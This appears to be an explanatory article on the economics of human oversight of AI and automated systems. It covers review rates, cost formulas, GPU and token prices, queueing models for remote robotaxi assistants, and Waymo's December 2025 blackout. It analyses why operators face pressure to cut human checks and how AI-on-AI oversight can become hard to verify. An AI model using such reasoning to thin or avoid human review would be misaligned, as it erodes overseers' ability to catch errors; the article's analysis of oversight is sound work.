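# Human oversight as a share of the cost of running AI systems

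## Machines that run all day and the people who check them

Human oversight is the work of people who monitor, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. Its cost is mostly wages, and how much it adds to the price of a service depends on how many machines share one person. An ordinary taxi, for example, needs a driver for every hour it is on the road, so putting twice as many cars out at night takes twice as many drivers. A driverless fleet shares a small staff of remote assistants, who advise vehicles from a distance without steering them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the American robotaxi company's assistants do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars. They respond when a car's software sends a specific request, and the software can use or reject their advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey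 based on letters to seven companies, found that every operator of driverless vehicles relies on remote assistants.

Some of the driver's wage therefore remains, as a smaller sum spread over many cars. A machine that the operator owns costs about the same whether idle or busy, so the cost per job falls as it works longer hours and does more. Having a person check every job adds the same cost each time. If both things hold, checking can become the largest part of the cost of doing one more job, which gives the operator a reason to cut it. The human share will fall, however, if the operator reduces human time faster than its other costs.

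### The terms

A hypothetical office helps define the terms. It owns a system that enters 500 supplier invoices a day into the accounts, and it pays a clerk to check some of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | What the operator pays for a machine or model whether or not it works, such as depreciation and financing | The office pays $940 a day for its system, holidays included |
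| Utilization | The share of available hours in which a machine does productive work | The system works 12 hours out of 24, or 50 percent |
| Average cost | Total cost divided by the number of actions, capital cost included | $1,000 a day over 500 invoices comes to $2 each |
| Marginal cost | The extra cost of one more action | One more invoice adds 2 cents of electricity and, on average, 10 cents of the clerk's time |
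| Review | One person's check of one action or result | The clerk compares one invoice with the system's entry |
| Handling time | The minutes a person spends on one review or one request for help | The clerk takes two minutes, which cost $1 |
| Review rate | The fraction of actions that a person checks | The clerk checks 50 invoices out of 500, or 10 percent |
| Escalation | A system's request that a person decide or help | A driverless car meets a closed road and sends a request to a remote assistant |
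| Oversight share | The cost of human oversight divided by total cost | The clerk costs $50 of the day's $1,000, or 5 percent |

Anyone citing the oversight share needs to state each time whether it is a share of average or marginal cost. On the same day, the clerk accounts for 5 percent of the office's average cost and more than four-fifths of its marginal cost (10 cents out of 12). The office can use the average cost to judge whether the whole arrangement pays, and the marginal cost to see what one more invoice costs and how much of that it could save by skipping the check.

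A salaried clerk with an idle afternoon can check one more invoice at no extra cost, and the office's costs rise later, all at once, when it has to hire a second clerk. The marginal figure misses this because it assumes the office pays for the clerk's time by the minute. It is a fair approximation for a large staff over several months, but a poor one for one person on a quiet night shift.

Utilization, as defined above, counts hours. *Capital Utilization* (Betancourt 2018) separates the duration of a machine's work from its intensity, which includes its speed. The same distinction applies to an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task over many steps. Running an agent through the night increases duration, and having it finish twice as many tasks in an hour increases intensity. Both changes spread the capital cost over more actions and produce more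 work that somebody might have to check.

### Three positions for the person

Engineers have long graded how much a machine may do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater machines. Such scales describe who decides, but the cost of oversight depends more on when the person acts and what triggers the work. These two factors distinguish three positions the person can hold.

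When a person approves each action before it happens, the review rate is 100 percent and the cost of review rises in proportion to the number of actions. Wages are only part of the expense, because the machine also sits idle while it waits for approval. It can work only when a reviewer is available, so its running time falls toward the length of a human working day unless the operator also pays for reviewers at night.

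A person can instead work as a remote assistant, who answers when the system sends a request. The cost of this role rises and falls with the number of requests, which is the number of actions multiplied by the fraction that lead to a request. If better software halves that fraction while the number of actions doubles, the number of requests stays the same, and the work of answering them stays roughly the same. There is still a minimum cost, because someone has to be on duty at all hours even if no requests come. The operator also has to decide how many machines each person on duty can serve, which is called the supervision ratio.

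Outsiders can seldom work out the cost of human oversight for driverless cars. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Several did say that a vehicle typically pulls over when it cannot reach an assistant in time. An operator that employs too few assistants may therefore save on wages but have more cars sitting idle.

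The last position is the audit, in which a person checks finished work. The operator decides how much to check. Auditing a fixed percentage of actions costs more as volume rises, while auditing a fixed number, say 200 a week, costs the same but covers a shrinking share of the actions. An auditor cannot stop a bad action, only repair the damage or prevent a repeat, which is tolerable for a miscoded invoice but much less so for a collision.

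Constant watching, such as a safety driver does behind the wheel of a self-driving car, falls outside all three. Its cost grows with hours of operation, and an operator who depends on it has to pay one wage per car, as the taxi owner does.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver's agent requests approval only in specified risky situations, not for every action as the name might suggest, so for cost purposes the approver belongs with the remote assistant. The operator, near the bottom of the paper's scale, must agree to every action the agent suggests before the agent carries it out. The observer is closest to the auditor, but may also watch the work as it happens.

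Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, and they can let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work. If they are right, the person's role is also a choice, and whoever makes it can consider what each role would cost.

### The claim, step by step

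The claim that oversight comes under pressure as machines work more has three parts:

1. Capital cost per action falls as the machine does more.
2. Human review then dominates the marginal cost, the cost of one more action.
3. Operators therefore come under pressure to remove human review.

Each can fail without the others. Capital cost per action necessarily falls with more use if the operator pays for the machine even when it is idle. Many users of AI don't pay this way. A company that rents a language model by the request pays nothing while it sends no requests, and the vendor spreads the capital cost over more use. The company benefits only if the vendor passes the saving on in its prices.

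Whether review dominates marginal cost varies by trade. It depends on the review rate, the handling time, the wage and what else each additional action uses up. A robotaxi trip consumes electricity and tyre rubber and brings the next cleaning closer, and running the car for more hours a day does not remove those costs. Human checking can also be quick. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. With a handling time that short, the human part of marginal cost may be too small to be worth cutting.

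The claim that cost pushes operators to remove human checkers is a prediction about behaviour, and it is the hardest part of the argument to test because an operator may have several reasons for removing them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default, an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action by Anthropic's coding agent, letting safe actions proceed and blocking risky ones. The cost argument predicts this kind of change, but Anthropic said both that the setting allows longer autonomous work and that, in the company's own tests, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. A wish to save human time and a wish for better protection would each lead to the same default, so the change cannot show which of them motivated it.

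Operators can also reduce the cost of human oversight without removing it. They can shorten each review, move people from approving beforehand to auditing afterwards, or improve the software until it needs help less often. Some of these changes leave the public as well protected as before, but others keep a person formally in place who no longer catches many problems. Another option is to hand the checking to machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations. It warns that the people in charge may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system.

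### Origins in the economics of shift work

The part of the claim about capital cost is much older than AI. It came up when economists asked why factory owners would leave expensive machines idle every night. Betancourt lists Marx and Alfred Marshall among the early writers on the subject, and Marris (1964) covered it in a book on multiple-shift work, *The economics of capital utilisation*.

*The Theory of Capital Utilization and the Putty-Rubber Production Function* (Clague, 1975) describes how an owner chooses between running a plant for one shift or two. A firm that must produce a given daily output can build a large plant and run it by day, or build a smaller one and run it day and night. The smaller plant saves capital cost, but the night shift earns higher wages. The owner picks the system with the lower combined daily cost of capital and labour, and the choice depends on capital's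 share of total cost. In one set of Clague's calculations, night wages are 50 percent above day wages and the owner cannot change the crew per machine once the machines are installed. Two shifts then cost 16 percent more than one when capital makes up a tenth of single-shift costs, and 8 percent less when it makes up four-tenths.

Foss (1985), in *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, states that firms in principle add hours until the saving on capital equals the extra cost of the late shift, chiefly labour. He estimated that American factories ran about 25 percent more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929, mainly because of shift work. Firms also ran large computers for very long hours because they were so expensive, but Foss noted that cheap small computers had weakened or even removed this incentive. By the same reasoning, cheap hardware gives an AI operator less reason to keep it busy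 around the clock, though it also makes human time a larger share of the remaining cost.

A standard formula for how labour and capital combine implied that an owner could run the whole plant at night with almost no workers, so night work could never lose much money. Clague called that conclusion absurd and chose a formula with a minimum crew, below which the machines could not all run. Automation has since made the nearly empty night shift an ordinary business plan. The minimum crew now consists largely of people who supervise, answer requests and make repairs, and its size limits how much owners can save on capital by running machines at night.

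The other half of the claim, that checking becomes the scarce input, comes from Catalini and colleagues. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling, while checking the work is still limited by human time. A manager who can judge one agent's output well cannot judge that of a hundred agents working at once, because there is not enough time. The paper concludes that firms will find it "privately rational" to deploy systems nobody has checked, since the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Its "verification" includes review as defined above, but also the time during which an error may go undiscovered while someone remains answerable for it, so staff hours alone would understate its cost.

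This model is theoretical and does not measure what any operator spends on people. MIT Sloan's press summary, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), states the premise more bluntly than the model does, calling the time a person needs to check AI's work "fixed by biology". In the paper, that time can shrink. Experienced people check faster, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in observability, tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. The hours in a reviewer's day are fixed, but the time each review takes depends partly on tools that operators can change.

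## Why the human share of cost rises with use

Handling time is one of seven quantities that determine what an action costs. They fit together in one line:

c = K/(H·a) + e + r·t·w

The average cost of an action, c, is the sum of three parts. The first is the capital cost per action, K/(aH), where K is the capital cost for a year, H is the number of hours the machine works in that year, and a is the number of actions it completes in an hour. The second, e, is the cost of the energy and computing that one action uses. The third is the human cost, rtw, where r is the review rate, t is the handling time in hours, and w is the reviewer's hourly wage. The oversight share of average cost is rtw/c. H appears only in the first part, so running the machine for more hours lowers the capital cost per action, leaves the other two parts unchanged, and raises the human share.

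*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a model of when an organisation would replace a person with software, splits the cost of AI in much the same way. Training is the fixed cost, so its cost per deployment falls as the number of deployments grows. Inference (running the trained model), integration, maintenance and oversight are recurring costs. According to the paper, this split does not support the claim that AI has zero marginal cost.

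### A worked example

Suppose a machine costs $20,000 a year and completes ten actions an hour. Each action costs 5 cents in energy and computing, and a person earning $30 an hour spends one minute checking it. The $20,000 is close to the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, for a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the one-year contract price at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, or about $20,600 for the year.

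| | 2,000 hours a year | 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Capital cost per action | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Energy and computing per action | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Review per action | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Average cost | $1.55 | $0.80 |
| Oversight share of average cost | 32% | 63% |
| Short-run marginal cost | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Oversight share of marginal cost | 91% | 91% |
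| Saving per action if the review rate falls to 5% | $0.475 | $0.475 |
| That saving as a share of average cost | 31% | 59% |
| That saving per machine-year | $9,500 | $38,000 |

The first column describes a machine that runs during office hours, and the second describes one that runs nearly all the time. Cutting the review rate to 5 percent saves 47.5 cents per action in both cases, but the second operator saves four times as much in a year because its machine carries out four times as many actions. These savings do not account for the cost of the mistakes that reviewers would have caught.

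### Average and marginal cost

Heavy use lowers the average cost of an action but not its short-run marginal cost. The owner pays the $20,000 whether or not the machine carries out one more action, so idle capital isn't part of the marginal cost. One more action costs 55 cents at either 2,000 or 8,000 hours of use, and the reviewer accounts for 91 percent of that in both cases.

The incentive to cut review therefore grows because the volume of reviews grows, not because each review has become a larger part of the next action's cost. Suppose an automated check would replace 95 percent of the reviews and cost $25,000 a year to build and maintain. The operator of the busy machine would gain $13,000 a year from it, while the operator of the office-hours machine would lose $15,500.

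If competition pushes the price of an action down toward its average cost, an operator that reviews every action on a busy machine has to charge about 80 cents, while a rival that reviews one in twenty can charge 32.5 cents. On lightly used machines, the same operators would charge $1.55 and about $1.08, a proportionally smaller gap that a careful firm could more easily explain to its customers.

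The 91 percent figure leaves out a cost that the operator may not see for months. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the true marginal cost of an agent's action includes expected liability, which is the probability of an error times the loss it would cause. Cheaper computing does not reduce that loss. An action with one chance in 10,000 of losing $10,000 carries an expected liability of $1. Adding this to the example raises marginal cost to $1.55 and lowers the reviewer's share to 32 percent. The paper asserts, as theory, that liability outweighs computing by orders of magnitude in contracts, settlements and regulatory filings. If it is right, review in those fields is a modest expense that protects against a larger one, and how much review is worth its cost depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

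Marginal cost rises once a machine runs every available hour, because the operator can then add an action only by dropping another or buying another machine. If the operator buys a machine, the cost of the extra action includes capital again. With 8,000 hours as the practical limit, the long-run marginal cost is the full 80 cents, and oversight makes up 63 percent of it. In a tight market the cost may be higher still, because the operator could have rented the hour to somebody else. According to SemiAnalysis, providers of on-demand GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, hold the rental price fixed for long periods while utilization moves up and down, and raise it when utilization reaches its limit.

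### Renting by the token

A deployer who rents a model pays by the token, the fragment of text in which vendors measure use. K drops out of the formula, and e now includes the vendor's capital cost. Suppose the tokens for one action cost 30 cents and the review still costs 50 cents. Average and marginal cost are then both 80 cents, and the oversight share is 63 percent however many hours the deployer's agents run. The share changes only if the price of tokens, the number of tokens per action or the cost of review changes.

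Token prices have fallen quickly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes since June. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. In September, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads, which are text the model has already processed, by 75 percent between two versions of its Fable model. A coding agent sends the whole previous conversation back to the model at every turn, and Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of its token costs.

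OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a wider market, since customers use OpenRouter to reach models from dozens of developers. It reports that the average price per token fell 84 percent between early January and late November. In the example, that fall would cut the token cost of one action from 30 cents to about 5 and raise the oversight share from 63 to 91 percent.

The 84 percent overstates what a typical deployer saved on a typical action, because customers moved toward cheaper models and agents' requests grew longer. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run and which mostly cost less, handled 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 73 percent in the week of November 9, 2026. The average agent request carried 11 times as many tokens as the average request by a person in December, and 24 times as many in October. Agents' computing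 still costs very little compared with human time. At the 12 cents per million tokens that agentic users paid in early November, October's average agent request of 86,200 tokens would cost about one cent, or little more than a second of a $30-an-hour reviewer's time, though an agent may need many such requests to finish a task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) price a whole benchmark run in *The Price of Progress*, which avoids the problem of comparing tokens. They combined test results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason.

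The human share of a deployer's costs therefore depends on whether it uses progress in AI to lower its spending or to buy the most capable model. If it keeps the task the same and switches each year to the cheapest adequate model, the 30 cents would fall to between 3 and 6 cents, and the human share would rise to around 90 percent. If it always buys the frontier model, it might pay 90 cents an action after a year, at the low end of the range, and the human share would fall to 36 percent.

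The first of these deployers may be overestimating how adequate its model is. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also estimates that cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but cautions that part of this fall may come from measuring ability with benchmarks. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A brittle model needs more checking, so a higher review rate would offset some of the saving on tokens.

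### Dearer chips, many of them idle

For anyone who owns hardware or rents it by the hour, prices have risen instead. SemiAnalysis recorded an increase in the one-year H100 contract price from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for deals with specialist cloud firms in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. These series measure different kinds of contract, so they are better evidence that prices rose than of how fast. If rent were the only capital cost in the example and the machine ran 8,000 hours, the oversight share would be 68 percent at $1.70 an hour and 59 percent at $2.74. Higher chip prices reduce the human share, but by much less than the move from 2,000 to 8,000 hours raised it.

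EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of model use fell 39 percent from October to November while GPU rents rose. Vendors can still charge less for tokens when chips are more expensive if they generate more tokens per chip-hour or accept thinner margins. Woolf finds signs of both: Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model took less computing to serve than its predecessor, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded to each other's price cuts.

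Hardware in ordinary companies is used far less than in either column of the example. *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) reports average GPU utilization of 5 percent in clusters on the three largest American clouds that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. Gil's company, Cast AI, sells software that reduces such waste and measured the clusters before any optimization, so they may not represent companies that manage their hardware well. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) puts the number of clusters at 23,000 and notes that organisations assign about 20 times the GPU capacity they use.

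At 5 percent of its possible output, the example machine would complete 4,380 actions a year. Capital cost would be $4.57 per action, the average cost would be $5.12, and the oversight share would be 10 percent. Doubling the machine's use would then save $2.28 per action, more than four times what the operator could save by abolishing review.

GPUs can be scarce while many sit idle because the companies that hold them do not give them up. SemiAnalysis found that holders of on-demand GPUs were unwilling to return them to the pool even after prices rose. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of clusters at the Chinese company Alibaba in which many GPUs were idle in total, but they were scattered across machines, lacked matching processors or were reserved by users.

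Large services seem to make fuller use of their hardware. *Harvest* (2026) collects measurements of GPU memory use, including an average of 43 percent at a major cloud provider's inference-only cluster and 42 percent at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. However, memory use is a rough guide to work done, because a model takes up memory even when it has no requests.

### The cost of waiting

In the example so far, the machine keeps running while people review its work. If each action needs approval first and reviewers work 2,000 hours a year, the machine also works only 2,000 hours, and an action costs $1.55 instead of 80 cents. The extra 75 cents is the cost of capital sitting idle at night and at weekends, and is more than the 50 cents spent on the review itself.

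Waiting also costs money during the shift. The example machine spends six minutes on each action. If it then waits another six for someone to approve the result, it completes five actions an hour instead of ten, and the capital cost per action doubles. At 8,000 hours a year, that adds 25 cents per action, half the cost of the reviewer's minute. Software can often avoid this loss by starting another task while it waits, and a deployer who pays by the token owes the vendor nothing for the pause. The delay then affects whoever wants the result. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI tools for chip design, points out that a faster generator may not shorten a project at all if its output was already waiting for a compulsory review.

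The obvious remedy is to have staff work at night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 workers. If each worker is away for five weeks a year for holiday and sickness, that rises to about 4.6. At $30 an hour, the post costs $262,800 a year before any leave or extra pay for night shifts.

Whether a second shift of human review pays for itself depends on how many machines share the reviewer. Suppose a machine gives a reviewer ten minutes of work an hour. Its owner could double output by adding a second shift, at $60,000 a year in wages, or by buying a second machine for $20,000, which the daytime reviewer has time to serve. Buying the machine is clearly better. For an owner with three machines, the two choices cost the same, because doubling output would take three more machines.

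With six machines, the reviewer is busy every minute, assuming that no two requests arrive at once, and staffing the extra hours is easy to justify. Suppose wages outside the day shift are half as much again, the premium Clague used in his calculations on factories. The average cost at 8,000 hours is then 99 cents, still well below the $1.55 of day-only running. Those wages would have to double, from $45 to $90 an hour, for the two average costs to be equal. An operator with a large fleet therefore has good reason to pay for human approval at night, provided it has enough work for the machines. A small operator has more reason to run without approval or to leave the machine off.

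### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

The same arithmetic applies to computing time. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs did housekeeping on data, and that this work apparently had to proceed in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that fraction but was most unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. The whole job could therefore run only five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the remaining work. Amdahl's law, which others drew from the paper, states that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon*, writing a design takes a fifth of the total time, so a tool that writes 20 times faster makes the whole process 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times as fast.

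In the cost formula, only the capital cost per action falls as use rises. Going from 2,000 hours to 8,000 cuts the average cost of an action by a factor of 1.9. No increase in hours or speed could cut it by more than a factor of 2.8, because 55 cents of computing and review would remain. Review accounts for 50 of those 55 cents, so an operator that already runs its machines at capacity has little left to cut besides review.

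Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to human effort. In the model, a task is a long series of decisions, a constant fraction of which are new to the agent. A person specifies the new decisions, checks the output and corrects errors, so doubling the number of decisions doubles the human effort. In simulations where 30 percent of decisions were new, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang concedes that this result is built into the assumptions and that the algebra adds little.

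The model is useful for identifying which assumption would have to fail for the human share not to rise. One is that a person must inspect the output to check it. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs remove that need in much of programming and mathematics, but strategy and design have nothing comparable. Liang also mentions Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that people use bigger machines for bigger jobs, in which a larger share of the work can run in parallel. The equivalent in oversight is work that does not grow with volume, such as writing an agent's rules or auditing a fixed number of actions a week.

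Under Amdahl's law, the human share would rise even if wages never changed. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* and other work of the 1960s, Baumol gave a reason to expect wages to rise too. In some jobs each worker produces more every year, while in others, such as teaching or playing in an orchestra, output per worker hardly changes. Employers in the second group still have to match pay in the first to keep their staff, so their services become steadily more expensive. Reviewing is like teaching in this respect as long as each review still takes one minute. If the wage in the example rose from $30 to $36 and nothing else changed, the oversight share at 8,000 hours would rise from 63 to 67 percent.

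A shrinking supply of qualified reviewers would also raise the human share of cost. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply to shrink because automation removes the junior work through which people learn to judge an expert's output. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

Both parallels weaken if machines can take over the slow part. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If people keep some tasks and capital only becomes more productive at the rest, capital's share of income falls toward zero, as Baumol's logic implies. If automation eventually reaches every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent.

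According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), better AI reduces the human share of the cost of doing the work in a single role if the elasticity of substitution is above one, meaning that when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms raise their use of AI relative to human labour by more than 1 percent. The paper models evaluation separately from execution, so applying this condition to checking extends it. The cost formula holds r and t fixed, so every action needs the same minute of human checking and the elasticity is zero. If an operator replaces human checks with automated ones whenever computing gets cheaper, the elasticity is above zero, and perhaps high enough for the human share to fall.

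### When the share does not rise

The oversight share rises only if machine cost per action falls by a larger proportion than human cost. Between the two columns of the worked example, capital and computing together fall from $1.05 to $0.30, a drop of 71 percent. Any one of the following changes would hold the share at 32 percent while the machine's use rose from 2,000 to 8,000 hours.

| What changes | From | To |
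|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 100% | 29% |
| Handling time | 60 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $8.57 |
| Energy and computing per action | $0.05 | $0.80 |

Where people act only on escalations, better software can reduce how often they need to step in without anyone deciding to check less. Better tools can shorten handling time, but so can careless reviewing, and cost figures alone don't distinguish the two. A wage of $8.57 isn't feasible in rich countries, so paying it means sending the work abroad.

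Computing would have to become 16 times as expensive per action. The recent rise in chip rents is far smaller than that. Greater use of reasoning could raise the cost that much, since 16 times is within the yearly range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of running frontier models.

Small improvements in review rate and handling time also multiply. An operator that halves both cuts the human cost to 12.5 cents an action, and its oversight share at 8,000 hours is 29 percent, lower than when the machine ran only in office hours. An operator that has to keep a post filled all night gains less, because the cost of the post per action falls only when more machines share it or each machine does more.

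## How many machines one person can oversee

The number of cars one remote assistant can support depends on how often each car needs help, how long the help takes and how long a car can safely wait for it.

### Staffing as a queue

If N machines each send λ requests an hour, and a person takes t hours to handle each one (the handling time in the cost formula), then N·λ·t people are busy on average. For example, if 100 cars each send one request every two hours, and each request takes one minute to handle, they create 50 minutes of work an hour, or enough for 0.83 of a person.

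One assistant could handle all the requests if they came at even intervals. But they come at random, so many arrive while the assistant is helping another car. With one person on duty, 83 percent of requests would have to wait, for six minutes on average, and a waiting car may be stopped in a traffic lane. The operator therefore needs more people than the average workload would require.

Call centres work out how many more with the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to the remote operators of driverless vehicles. Write A for the average number of people busy, N·λ·t, and s for the number on duty. The probability that a request has to wait is

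P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(s−1)/(s−1)! + X), where X = (A^s/s!) · s/(s − A)

The terms in the bracket are the relative likelihoods of having no requests in progress, one request, two, and so on. X covers all the cases in which all s people are busy, so P is the fraction of the time when nobody is free to take a new request. For a hundred cars and three people, the terms before X add up to 2.18 and X is 0.134, which makes P about 6 percent.

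The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take a short time and a few take much longer. It also requires s to be larger than A, because otherwise work arrives at least as fast as the people on duty can do it, and the queue keeps growing.

### Why large fleets need fewer people per car

| | 100 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people busy | 0.83 | 8.33 |
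| People on duty | 3 | 14 |
| Supervision ratio | 33 cars per person | 71 cars per person |
| Requests that have to wait | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Average delay for those that wait | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Share of time each person is busy | 28% | 60% |

The larger fleet has ten times as many cars, running the same software, but needs fewer than five times as many people. Busy and quiet moments partly cancel out across a thousand cars, so the margin of spare staff grows from 2.2 people to 5.7, much more slowly than the workload.

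At $262,800 a year for each round-the-clock post, staffing costs $7,884 per car in the small fleet and $3,679 in the large one. Growth of this kind lowers oversight's share of average cost, because each new car adds its full capital cost but a less than proportional amount in wages. A rising supervision ratio is therefore weak evidence that the cars have become more capable. *Deep Dive* (avmarketstrategist, 2026) reports that WeRide went from 10 to 40 vehicles per person in about a year, an increase that could come from better software, a bigger fleet or both.

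The same arithmetic means that big operators need fewer assistants per car than small ones. Ten companies with 100 cars each would need 30 assistants between them, while one company with all 1,000 cars would need 14. An operator can also share assistants across its cities. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

Goodall applied this to the extreme case in which all driving in the United States was automated. If each vehicle needed help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged in California in 2018, and each instance took five minutes, 19,072 people working shifts could support the whole country. The result depends heavily on that 2018 rate.

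### Fan-out

Researchers in human-robot interaction have approached the limit from the side of the person. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can run at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

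fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A car that runs for two hours and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 121. Even the thousand-car fleet has only 71 cars per person. The number is lower than the fan-out because fan-out assumes that each robot needs attention just as the person finishes with the previous one.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included the time drones spend waiting, which this definition leaves out. A drone may wait in a queue, while the operator assesses the situation, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent. Failure to notice accounted for most of the loss, and it still reduced capacity by 36 percent when the drones were automated enough that the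 operator only handled exceptions.

A robotaxi sends a request when it needs help, so nobody has to spot the problem, but the remote assistant still has to understand an unfamiliar street before answering. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tests ways for one operator to handle parallel requests from several vehicles at road works, lists the burden of switching between vehicles as an open question. The queueing formula can account for that burden only as a longer handling time.

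People also make more mistakes when they are busy too much of the time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Each participant controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were significantly less aware of the situation. They propose that performance starts to decline markedly once a person is busy more than 70 percent of the time.

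If the 70 percent threshold also holds for remote assistants, it limits the savings from scale. By the Erlang formula, 10,000 cars would need 100 assistants to keep the share of requests that wait to 5 percent, but each assistant would be busy 83 percent of the time. Keeping them at 70 percent would take about 120 people, or 84 cars per person, and a larger fleet would not improve that ratio. Redirecting missiles in a simulator differs from answering short questions about traffic cones for eight hours, so the threshold for remote assistants could be higher or lower.

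### When the requests arrive together

The savings from scale depend on cars needing help independently of one another. If 100 of the thousand cars stop at the same moment and each needs ten minutes of a person's time, they create 1,000 minutes of work. Ordinary requests occupy an average of 8.3 of the 14 people on duty, so the other 5.7 or so would need nearly three hours to clear the backlog. Even if all 14 ignored the rest of the fleet, they would need 71 minutes.

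An operator would have to keep 42 people on duty to clear such a backlog in half an hour. The extra 28 posts would cost $7.4 million a year, or about $7,400 per car, which is twice what the company pays for its ordinary staff. The extra staff would have nothing to do on nearly every night of the year.

A general rise in requests can have the same effect as a sudden stop. The three assistants who serve 100 cars could in principle keep up if every car requested help 3.6 times as often, but the 14 who serve 1,000 cars would fall behind at 1.7 times the normal rate. Large fleets cost less per car to staff because they have proportionally less spare capacity, which also makes them more vulnerable when something affects many cars at once.

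Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a staffing method for requests that come in large batches. When a car predicts difficulty ahead, it sends a batch of simulations of what might happen, and different people advise on each one. The backlog jumps when a batch arrives, then shrinks as people work through it. In this model the number of staff grows in line with the size of the batch, so the operator loses the staffing savings that come from random requests averaging out. The paper still finds remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

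No affordable staff of remote drivers could help every vehicle in a city if they all stopped at once. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any given moment. If all of them needed a remote driver, they would outnumber the remote drivers in his estimate for the whole country by nearly eight to one.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

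The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car stays where it is until an assistant answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's filing describes the first hours as uneventful. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

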